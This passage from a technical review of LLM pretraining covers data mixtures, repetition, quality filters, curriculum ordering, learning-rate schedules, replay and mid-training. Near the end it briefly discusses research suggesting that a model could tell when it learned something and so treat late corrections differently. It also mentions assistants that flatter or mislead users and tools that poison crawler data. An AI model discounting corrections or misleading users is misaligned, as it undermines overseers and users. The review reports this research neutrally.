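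Li and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mid-training mixture for one with 55 billion. (These models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, 1.2 billion in the largest.) The chosen mixture improved benchmark performance by up to 3% over earlier methods, and the search needed half as much compute. Developers have more freedom to choose the mixture in mid-training because the stage is short.

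The length of training has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues note that code and mathematics, which are more regular than ordinary prose, speed up learning when the token budget is small, so small experiments tend to favour them. As training gets longer, their benefit fades and varied web text becomes more valuable.

Mixtures found with very small proxies also often fail to carry over to mathematics and code, according to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026). A model with a million parameters can't solve school mathematics problems under any mixture, so its scores on them are of little use for comparing mixtures. For code and mathematics, Baniecki and colleagues used proxies with 100 million parameters and measured how well they predicted the benchmark's text instead of how many answers they got right. In one of their tests, a formula fitted to 30-million-parameter models ranked mixtures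 for 100-million-parameter models almost perfectly. That supports using proxies to choose mixtures for models about three times their size, but commercial models are thousands of times larger.

### Running out of the good sources

A small run can also hide a shortage of data. If a source has *S* tokens and gets a share *w* of a run of *N* tokens, the model trains on it *wN*/*S* times. A source of 10 billion tokens with a 5% share of a 6-trillion-token run would have to supply 300 billion tokens, so the model would train on it 30 times. A proxy trained on 1 billion tokens would take only 50 million from the same source, without repeating any documents, so its results would overstate the source's value in the full run.

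Each repeat of a document usually teaches the model less than the one before, and eventually the model overfits, getting better at predicting the repeated documents and worse at predicting new ones. Repeating a document also repeats its wording, and models need varied wording to make good use of a fact.

Developers therefore limit how far they upsample a source. According to Baniecki and colleagues, RegMix allows up to 15 times a source's natural share, and Olmix (a method from the Allen Institute for AI) allows up to four passes over the data. They allow no repetition in their own main experiments. Olmo 3 was trained on each mathematical web page about four and a half times on average.

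A limit of four passes may be stricter than necessary for a small source in a large mixture. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) draws on more than 2,000 training runs and finds that a scarce source can be reused 15 to 20 times when the rest of the mixture is generic text. That is far more than when a model trains on the scarce source alone, because the generic text limits overfitting. The best number of repetitions depends on the amount of scarce text, the computing budget and the model's size. The study chose this number for performance on the scarce subject, so the repetition could still affect the model's other abilities.

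The same paper compares strict and loose quality filters. Which works better depends largely on how much the filtered text has to be repeated, so developers need to know how much text will pass a filter before they set its threshold. With small pools of text, the top 1% by quality ran out quickly and the model overfitted, so a broader selection did better. The stricter selection did better with larger pools.

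### What quality classifiers prefer

Many quality filters rely on a classifier, and the examples developers train it on determine which pages it rates as high quality. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, introduced FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset built from 96 web crawls, and a smaller selection from it called FineWeb-Edu. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated a sample of pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those ratings then scored the whole dataset. DCLM instead used a classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from a mix of example answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

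Both projects improved benchmark scores significantly but removed about 90% of the data. The text they kept resembled a lesson or a clear explanation, which is reasonable for a model that answers exam questions. But a diary, a local news item or an argument between neighbours can be well written and still score poorly by this standard.

*Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and found that filtering for quality also changes the proportions of each. A preference for educational text presumably increases the share of science and reduces the share of fashion, even if the developer didn't intend it. Choosing the topic proportions deliberately improved the results of existing quality filters, which suggests that the proportions those filters produced by accident weren't the best ones. Datakit's buckets avoid part of this problem because the developer can raise the quality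 of the fashion pages without reducing their number.

A high score also doesn't mean that a page is correct. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages and code from tools that people use to feed bad data to AI crawlers. The curation pipelines in the study failed to separate defective content from clean content of the same kind. A classifier that has learned what a good explanation looks like may still accept a well-presented false one, so developers need separate checks on accuracy or on where a text came from.

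### Writing down what quality means

Generative curation, which Liang introduced in December 2026, replaces the examples with written instructions. A language model follows them and either writes out the useful part of a web page or rejects the page. Besides the large increase over DCLM, the method produced 1.3 times as many tokens as Nemotron-CC, a newer dataset whose makers had already tried to discard less.

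Liang measured the results in bits per byte, which is the model's loss converted to bits and divided by the text's length in bytes. This allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters all did better on the new data than on either baseline, by up to 12.9%.

Running a large language model over the entire web would cost too much, so Liang trained a chain of three small models to imitate it. The chain's decisions to keep or reject a page matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. The chain also lowered the best bits-per-byte result by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger models. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

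Anyone can read a written description of quality and object to it, which is harder with a classifier whose criteria are spread over thousands of labelled examples. But small classifiers still classify most of the text, and where their results depart from the description, readers can't tell why from the description alone. The gains so far are also in prediction, in fairly small models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the computing power needed for the same benchmark performance by a factor of 12, while replacing the model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas the 2025 data came from much broader crawls and more sophisticated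 filtering. The small size of the models matters because large models may be harmed less by poor text.

Patel and Han doubt that the advantage is as large for leading models. They argue that a small model can store only some of what is in its training data, while a large one has spare capacity and can learn useful patterns from mediocre text. A developer who filters heavily would also have to repeat the surviving text dozens of times in a long training run. Patel and Han didn't test large models, but the results on repetition and the success of generative curation, which keeps more text, both support their view.

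### What the benchmark leaves out

A mixture chosen by regression is only as good as the score the regression predicts. In one experiment, Baniecki and colleagues optimised a mixture of 24 web topics for HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The method raised four topics to their maximum shares: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A gentler version of the calculation added social life, fashion and beauty, games, and industry, but still excluded the other 16 topics, including science and politics.

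This is a sensible answer to the researchers' question, since descriptions of people cooking, exercising or undressing probably do help a model predict everyday scenes. But few developers would want an assistant trained on that mixture, and a different set of tests can lead to the opposite choice. *Olmix* (2026) suggests that the best mixtures of web topics may leave out adult content altogether, because it contributes little to the scores. Ai2, which developed Olmix, evaluated its models on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense questions. Neither set of tests measured how training on a lot of adult content, or none, affects a model's behavior.

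Using more benchmarks helps only if they measure the right things. Li and colleagues' method lets the developer combine any number of benchmark scores and weight each one, so in principle one of them could test behaviour. This looks feasible for some behaviours even with small models. In the earlier nurse example, swapping the shares of two sources weakened the association between nurses and women, and a developer could measure a change like that in a proxy model and include it in the regression.

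This method can't test for other behaviours. A 30-million-parameter model can't hold a useful conversation, so a developer can't use it to find out whether a mixture will produce an assistant that flatters or misleads its users. In their survey, Chen and colleagues expect that relying too heavily on narrow or biased sources could make later safety training harder, but they give no measurements. To check, a developer would have to train several larger models on different mixtures, give them the same post-training, and compare the finished assistants. That would take far more compute than the small runs, which are attractive mainly because they need so little.

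## Does it help to sort training data from easy to hard?

Developers usually shuffle training data so that the model sees the same blend of easy and hard text throughout training. Curriculum learning replaces the shuffle with a planned order, normally from easy to hard. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) traces the idea to experiments in the early 1990s by Jeffrey Elman, who trained a small network on English sentences in phases of growing complexity. Children hear simpler language first, and researchers hope that a model that starts with the basics will need less text to learn the rest.

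### Scoring and scheduling

Nobody can grade billions of documents by hand, so a program has to score their difficulty. The simplest score is length in tokens. Another is lexical diversity, or how varied the vocabulary is. "The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug" has 8 different words out of 13, a ratio of 0.62. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio, so researchers often use a measure that corrects for length, such as MTLD. A third score, the compression ratio, compares a text's size before and after compression, which removes repetition.

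Other difficulty scores, such as perplexity, come from a model. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss on a text, so a loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20. A text with high perplexity may be difficult, or it may be garbled.

Scoring text for difficulty costs very little. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, computed six difficulty scores for 10 billion tokens for less than $2 each. Training a small model on that much text took about 84 hours on a high-end chip.

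The developer also has to decide how quickly the difficulty should rise. The strictest option is to sort every document by its score and go through the list once. Pacing is looser. The developer divides the corpus into groups by difficulty, decides how much to take from each, and samples at random within a group. Linear pacing takes the same amount from every group. Under quadratic pacing, with *N* groups numbered from the easiest up and a total budget of *T* tokens, group *i* supplies

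$$t_i = T\,\frac{i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^2}$$

Quadratic pacing with ten groups takes about a quarter of the training text from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest, so it changes which text the model is trained on, as well as the order. Interleaving goes from easy to hard several times during training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, split a run of 10 billion tokens into ten such rounds.

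### A head start, and where it comes from

Zhang and colleagues trained more than 200 models, mainly with 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of English web text, and averaged their results on eight benchmarks. When the data was strictly sorted from easy to hard, models using five of the six difficulty scores outperformed a shuffled baseline for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. In the more successful settings, models reached the baseline's best performance with 18% to 45% fewer training steps, although the 45% figure is for reaching 99.5% of that performance.

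It is hard to predict which settings will work. Interleaving with the compression ratio cut the number of steps by 41.7% and raised the best score by 2.2%. Lexical diversity worked with strict sorting but did worse than shuffling when interleaved. With this many combinations, some would look good by luck, so Zhang and colleagues ran six of the stronger ones three times each, and the gains held on average. But the benchmarks were difficult for such small models. One model did no better than guessing, scoring 19% on a set of mostly four-choice science questions and 49% on a two-choice test, so these tests provide little evidence about the effect of order.

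A model halfway through a sorted corpus has trained on only the easier half. Its early lead might come from not having reached the junk at the hard end, in which case the curriculum is working as a filter. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three settings where performance peaked early. They shuffled all the text the model had trained on up to its best point and trained a new model on it. The new model beat the ordinary baseline, so selection accounts for part of the benefit. But it did worse than the model trained on the same text in order, which suggests that order matters too. The test slightly favours the ordered model, because the researchers cut the data off where that model did best.

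Their most practical result comes from using a curriculum as a warm-up. They trained the model on 10 billion sorted tokens, then on another 10 billion shuffled ones. Continuing from the end of the sorted phase gave a score 2.6% above a baseline trained on the same text shuffled throughout. Continuing from the best point in the sorted phase gave a 3.5% gain, but that model wasn't trained on the hardest text, so 2.6% is the fairer estimate of the effect of order. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.0% from a similar warm-up, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model was still about 3.1% ahead after 100 billion tokens.

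This is good evidence that order can improve a small model's final score as well as how fast it learns. The result may not carry over directly to ordinary training, because Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, while developers usually lower it as a curriculum reaches its hardest text.

### Longer training

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the text by the average age at which people learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs, and compared each order with a shuffle of the same text. In another pair of runs, using 1-billion-parameter models, they compared only the verb-variety order with shuffling.

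To see whether data order changed how models learned, Elgaar and Amiri calculated 14 statistics from the models' weights at regular points in training. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. This is a statistical method that infers which of a few unseen stages a process is in at each point. Models trained on every order went through the same sequence of stages and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. The analysis of stages covers only the 14-million-parameter models, so larger models might behave differently.

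Order did affect stability. One way to measure this is the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2}$$

where *G* is the average update that the training examples call for and Σ describes how much individual examples depart from it. A high value means that the updates are noisy. Shuffled text gave noisier updates in models of 14 to 70 million parameters, but the difference was small and inconsistent from 160 million upwards. Small models trained on shuffled text also deteriorated late in training, when their loss began to rise again. At 410 million parameters, order made little difference to stability, and the differences at 1 billion were small too.

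Elgaar and Amiri tested whether models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The order of the training data made a clear difference for only a few kinds of sentence. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of them: clauses with a moved object, such as "what she bought", and sentences with phrases such as "at most".

| Parameters | Moved object, verb order | Moved object, shuffled | "At most", frequency order | "At most", shuffled |
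|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6 | 42.4 | 35.5 | 61.9 |
| 31 million | 74.2 | 55.5 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| 70 million | 77.5 | 63.9 | 43.8 | 75.5 |
| 160 million | 76.2 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 95.3 |
| 410 million | 82.2 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 85.6 |

The direction of the sort also mattered, at least for one small model. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order for a 31-million-parameter model, it lost much of its accuracy advantage.

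These results are compatible with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found in larger models. The two teams used different text and scores. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured how quickly a model learns early on, whereas the clearest benefit in the Pythia runs was avoiding a late breakdown. Since that breakdown mainly affects very small models, preventing it probably matters little to developers of large ones.

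Shuffling may be hard to beat because models learn easy things first anyway. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to copy a word first and to do multistep arithmetic much later. They usually learned tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the separate skills. The order was similar across four families of models trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy. The similarity disappeared when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

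### Ten million words

Researchers have tested curricula most extensively in the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears. The main tracks limit training data to 10 million or 100 million words. Many entrants have sorted the text by sentence length, vocabulary or grammatical complexity, or put speech to children before books and encyclopedias.

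*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that these hand-made orders have not consistently helped. Some have succeeded, such as an entry described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that beat random order on 10 million words by sorting on linguistic complexity. But in *CLIMB* (2023), the measure of vocabulary difficulty that worked best on one grammar test did worse than another measure on other language tasks. *Level Up* (2026) notes that detailed studies of curricula find benefits mainly when data are scarce or noisy. BabyLM data are scarce, so the mixed results there are discouraging.

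Orders based on a model's own training have done better. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on shuffled text, then scored each document by how closely the model update it would produce matched the average update for the whole corpus, so typical documents scored higher than unusual ones. They compared 14 orders, including random order, on three datasets and two model designs. Orders based on these scores raised average accuracy by up to 12.4 percentage points for RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words within a text, and by up to 4.6 points for Llama.

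But sorting from high to low influence worked about as well as sorting from low to high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from putting similar documents in the same batch, in which case starting with easy documents matters little. Some of the gains may also reflect poor baselines. Two of the three Llama models trained in random order ended training with a higher loss on unseen text than they started with, a sign that training had gone wrong.

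### When "easy" means "code"

Sorting by difficulty usually also sorts by source, which makes most of the results hard to interpret. Elgaar and Amiri scored text using lists of English words, and words missing from the lists could count as zero, so computer code and tables of numbers scored as very easy. In the frequency order, code from GitHub and posts from Stack Exchange came early, medical abstracts came near the middle, and general web pages came late. The hard end of the verb order contained vocabulary lists that translated one Spanish verb after another.

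The mixture of sources changes during training in these orders, so any benefit could come from the timing of code or web pages rather than from rising difficulty. Elgaar and Amiri say their experiments can't separate these explanations. A cleaner test would sort documents within each source and keep the proportions of sources constant throughout training. Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to this test, because the mix of sources stayed fairly steady in most of their influence-based orders. A changing mixture is therefore unlikely to explain their gains, though grouping similar documents plausibly could.

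*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers sorted only general text by lexical complexity. They mixed in code and mathematics separately at fixed proportions, which partly avoided the problem that lexical complexity can misjudge difficulty. For example, a substantial program for building a grid scored among the simplest 0.01% of code files, while a two-line script that loads a data file scored among the most complex.

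The developers tested this schedule by training two 7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. Compared with random order, loss fell from 1.99 to 0.81 bits per byte on code and from 0.97 to 0.94 on mathematics, but rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on three general benchmarks. This is an odd result for a curriculum, because the developers had sorted the general text, where the model got worse, but not the code or mathematics, where it improved.

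The size of the improvement on code is also unreliable. The evaluation samples for code were not matched between the two models, and the developers treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect. They also removed extremely complex documents, most of them garbled, from the sorted run but not from the random one. Without a reshuffling control like the one Zhang and colleagues used, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from order. The developers still used the schedule for the first 0.99 trillion tokens of ZGCM-1's training, then stopped sorting by complexity.

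### When hard problems teach easy ones

Difficulty is easier to define in fine-tuning, and results there suggest when a curriculum might work. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three kinds of problem. Easy-to-hard order was best for Sudoku, with 20.5% accuracy against 16.4% for random order. Random order was best for programming, at 60.7% against 58.0%. For mathematics, the best schedule was a curriculum that drew half of each stage's examples from all difficulty levels.

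Ding and Ye explain this by how much practice at one level helps with another, which they measure as

$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i^{\top} g_j}{g_i^{\top} g_i}$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>* are the gradients of the loss on problems at levels *i* and *j*, which determine how training on each level changes the weights. A value of 1 means that training on level *j* reduces the loss on level *i* as much as training on level *i* does. A negative value means that training on level *j* makes the model worse at level *i*. Training on hard Sudoku puzzles kept improving the model's performance on easy ones, so it could stop training on the easy ones. In mathematics and programming, this transfer was much weaker, and the model needed to keep training on easier problems.

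El-Naggar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained small models from scratch on 96 artificial languages. The models started with three-word sentences and worked up to eight-word ones, with only a few shorter sentences mixed into each later stage. They predicted short sentences worse than models that saw sentences in random order, but often did as well or better on sentences longer than any in the training data.

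Even in fine-tuning, the advantage of sorting can disappear in a fair comparison. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compares easy-to-hard order with the reverse order and with a fixed mixture that gives the model the same overall exposure to each difficulty level. Across three models and three training budgets, easy-to-hard order never gave the highest accuracy on the hardest questions.

These studies measured prediction, grammar and problem-solving, so they don't show whether sorting by difficulty changes how a finished assistant behaves. When to introduce safety data is a separate question. There is also little reason to expect sorting to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, since the sorted corpus still contains every document.

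## Why does it matter what a model reads last?

Little training follows the text a model reads last, so later updates have less chance to overwrite what the model learned from it. But developers usually make updates smaller toward the end of training, so late text also changes the weights less, and saving the best data for last can waste it.

### How the learning rate falls

The learning rate sets how far each batch of text moves the weights. At every step, training multiplies the batch's gradient by it:

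$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here *θ<sub>t</sub>* stands for the weights at step *t*, *g<sub>t</sub>* for the gradient and *η<sub>t</sub>* for the learning rate. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the learning rate acts as a hidden weight on each document. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the document's effect on the model.

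Developers lower the learning rate because gradients are noisy. Each batch is a small sample of the corpus, so its gradient partly reflects whichever documents happened to be in it. Large updates make fast progress, but near a good solution this noise keeps moving the weights away from it. Smaller updates let the weights settle.

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, following half a cosine wave. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate during a short warmup, holds it at its peak for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes an open model whose decay phase took up 8% of training, or 80 billion tokens. The developers switched to high-quality data for that phase, while the learning rate fell from 0.01 to about 0.00005.

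If the learning rate stays at its peak for the first 90% of steps and then falls linearly to zero, it averages half its peak over the last 10%. It is down to a tenth of its peak when the final 1% of steps begins, so it averages a twentieth over that stretch. Under a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate averages less than 1% of its peak over the last 10% of steps.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained under the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, with and without a larger share of curated text, such as books and academic papers, in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the extra curated text had the best average benchmark score, 38.10. Under the cosine schedule, the extra curated text slightly lowered the score.

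The team suspects that a model needs time to adjust to a new mix of text, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for it to do so. If the rate ended at a tenth of its peak, as in the team's general comparison of schedules, it averaged only about 11% of the peak while the cosine run trained on the curated text, which fits this explanation. But the drop was small, and with only four runs it could be chance.

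### Measuring what a finished model retains

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found a way to see which parts of a training run a model retains best. They take the finished model, go back through its training batches in their original order, and compute its loss on each one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\, \theta_T)$$

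*B<sub>t</sub>* is the batch from step *t*, and *θ<sub>T</sub>* denotes the final weights. Plotting these losses gives a training re-evaluation curve. The batches all come from the same random mix, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them equally. Instead it dips, usually late in the run. The model does about as well on early batches as on text it has never seen.

Bergsma and colleagues proposed placing the best data where the curve is lowest. To test this, they trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a mix with extra code. For each of three schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mix in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, loss on unseen text from the code mix was lowest when they placed the mix at the curve's lowest point.

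One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The best place for good data was before the cut, while updates were still large, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly afterward. When the rate falls steadily to zero, the dip comes slightly before the end of training, as *Straight to Zero* (2025) also reports.

Nobody wants to train a large model twice to find the dip, so Bergsma and colleagues predict it from the training settings. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, slightly shrinks all the weights at every step, by the learning rate times a constant *λ* called weight decay. The share of the final weights that comes from the update at step *i* is then

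$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

This formula contains both opposing effects. The learning rate *η<sub>i</sub>* is small for late updates, while the product is small for early updates because weight decay shrinks them at every later step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update keeps about 37% of its size after another 10,000 steps.

Old updates also become less useful as the rest of the weights change around them. The full prediction therefore includes how far training had progressed:

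$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}(\hat t) = 1 - c(\hat t)^{p}\, \hat t^{\,m}$$

Here *t̂* is the fraction of training completed, and *c* is the share from the previous formula, rescaled. The researchers set *p* to 0.5 and used models with 111 million parameters to work out how to choose *m*. The predicted curves had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones, even for models 30 times larger.

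In their largest test of placement, the benefit was small. They took a 3.9-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on 18 billion more, including 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Placing the mathematics halfway through, at the dip, worked better than placing it at the end for all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, though, the model was worse at mathematics than before the extra training, even with the mathematics placed at the dip.

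### Llama 3's last three steps

The curves may also explain a puzzling result in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta tested whether late training on the practice problems from GSM8k, a set of school math questions, would improve scores on unseen questions from the same set. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0%, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta took this to mean that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need the practice.

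Bergsma and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that the larger model could have learned almost nothing from the problems, however useful they were. Its final phase lasted 40 million tokens, or about three steps at 16 million tokens per batch. The learning rate fell from 1% of its peak to zero during that phase, so the rates for those steps added up to no more than about 2% of the peak.

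This account assumes that Meta's test used the same final phase as the released model, whose late data did not include benchmark training sets. Meta's explanation could also be partly right, since a strong model has less room to improve. Giving the larger model the same problems at a higher learning rate would help settle the question but would be expensive.

### Keeping updates large for good data

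Luo and colleagues studied the same conflict over whole training runs. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, sorting gave a much lower loss than shuffling on unseen high-quality text. As they made the learning-rate decay longer or steeper, this advantage shrank until it was negligible. The test text resembled what the sorted models had read last, which favours sorting, but this was true under every schedule, so it can't explain why the advantage shrank.

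Their remedy, Curriculum Model Averaging, keeps the learning rate constant and averages the weights of the last six checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Noise pushes the copies in different directions, so averaging cancels some of it, much as a lower learning rate would. The model still makes full-size updates on the good data at the end. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by rising quality |
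|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Averaging did worse than warmup-stable-decay on shuffled data but did best on sorted data, though it beat the strongest standard method by only 0.4 points. The gain was 1.2 points when Luo and colleagues trained on ordinary web text first and better text afterwards, as in mid-training. Sorting was also worthwhile with a milder remedy, which was to let the learning rate fall only to about a third of its peak.

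A much longer run gives the method mixed support. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a decaying learning rate, the model scored 55.99 when the later data was shuffled and 57.17 when it was sorted, so sorting kept most of its benefit despite the decay. Adding a stretch at a constant learning rate and averaging raised the score to 57.81, but this was the better of two such stretches the team tried. The other scored 56.80, lower than sorting with ordinary decay. Some benchmark questions may also have leaked into the late data, though the full method still scored higher than shuffling after both models had the same fine-tuning.

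A curriculum sorted by quality also has a practical drawback, because it starts with the worst text, which can destabilise a model early in training. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) describes another small model, whose developers sorted the data only in the last three phases of training to avoid this.

Changing the batch size is another way to get more from good data. Smaller batches give more updates from the same amount of text, but each update is noisier because it averages over fewer documents. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, reason that developers can use smaller batches with cleaner text. If the cleaner text produces noise with a quarter of the variance, a batch a quarter of the size gives four times as many updates with about the same noise. They shrink the batch when the better data arrives, then enlarge it again near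 the end. In mid-training for a 15-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy by 1.70 points over warmup-stable-decay and by 2.98 over a cosine schedule.

A developer who does lower the learning rate should probably wait until the model has read most of the good data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs, most of which moved from web text to mathematics. In each of 19 comparisons, the best results came from holding the rate at its peak after the new data arrived and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

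### Forgetting and replay

A model that trains only on new material tends to get worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss measures only the model's errors on the new text, so nothing stops training from changing weights that the model also uses for earlier material, such as French or history. Replay mixes some of the earlier kind of text into the new training data, so the loss measures errors on both.

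In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) compared training a model on a mix of 20% code and 80% web text with switching it entirely to code. They then fine-tuned both models, each with 160 million parameters, on Python programs. The model trained on the mix had a lower loss on both web text (5.08 against 5.37) and Python (2.13 against 2.22). However, it had also started training on code much earlier, so replaying web text may not explain all of the difference.

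Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested more directly whether replay helps a model learn new material. They gave 150-million-parameter models 4 million tokens of specialist text within a total training budget of 4 billion tokens. To match a model fine-tuned with replay, a model fine-tuned without it would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics, or 1.09 times as much code. In 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay during fine-tuning improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. Replay helped most when the specialist material had been rare in pretraining.

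In mid-training, part of the benefit probably comes from the learning rate. In the earlier example, specialist text that fills the last 1% of steps gets an average of 5% of the peak rate. If the developer mixes it half and half with web text, the same specialist text is spread over the last 2% of steps, where the rate averages 10% of the peak, so each specialist document has about twice the effect.

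*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* supports this explanation. With the amount of mathematics fixed, replay improved the model's predictions of mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but made them worse when the rate was constant. Replay protected performance on web text in both cases, so a developer who wants a general-purpose model has a reason to use it even with a constant rate.

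The learning rate is a weaker explanation for Kotha and Liang's fine-tuning results, because they gave fine-tuning its own schedule and tuned it separately. Replay may help in fine-tuning by limiting overfitting, since the models trained on the small specialist dataset several times.

### A trace of when the model learned something

Training order also leaves a trace inside the model. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model couldn't identify the people. They then asked the model about each string and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

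The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order the model was trained on them. A simple classifier could tell names in the first set from names in the last by their activations with over 90% accuracy, including names the classifier hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on an old set again, that set moved to the recent end of the line. Even after 30 more passes through all six sets shuffled together, the classifier was about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

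The model could also learn to report this information. After some practice, it could say with about 80% accuracy when it had learned names that weren't in the practice set. A model could therefore, in principle, treat a late correction differently from what it had learned earlier. The experiments don't show a model doing this on its own, and they cover fine-tuning, where the stages are short and distinct, rather than pretraining.

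### Why mid-training is a cheap place to intervene

Mid-training comes late, so little training follows to overwrite it, and under a suitable schedule the updates are still large. It is also short, taking between 2% and 20% of training in published models that Liu, Neubig and Xiong cite.

New material is harder to teach once the learning rate has fallen to zero. Kotha and Liang found that ordinary fine-tuning needed 2.77 times as much instruction data as mid-training to reach the same loss, and 9.92 times as much code. They ask developers to release models from before the decay so that others can continue training from there. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models pretrained without decay did better after fine-tuning.

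Developers save the most on experiments, because they can train many versions from one checkpoint without repeating pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its developers compared four mid-training mixtures in runs of 10 billion tokens each, which together used about 3% as many tokens as pretraining. Meta judged small datasets in a similar way, making each one 30% of a 40-billion-token run that started from a half-trained Llama.

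In the Index project, Li and colleagues trained two versions of a model from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps each. The only difference was that 7% of one version's data consisted of instructions with answers. That version scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (51.21 vs. 43.75), and on GSM8k (28.89 vs. 12.81), but lower on HellaSwag (57.80 vs. 63.21). The team warns that instruction data can inflate benchmark scores, so the gains may partly reflect practice with the question format.

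Mid-training is much better suited to adding knowledge than to keeping it out. By the time it starts, the model has already trained on most of its corpus, and leaving virology out of the last 100 billion tokens does not remove what it learned from the trillions before them. A developer who wants the model never to learn a subject has to filter the pretraining data as well.

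## Can removing text keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

To test a data filter, researchers train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, then compare what each knows. They usually ask about proxy knowledge, which is harmless but tends to go together with dangerous knowledge. A public test with real answers about weapons would itself be dangerous, so they rarely ask about weapons directly.

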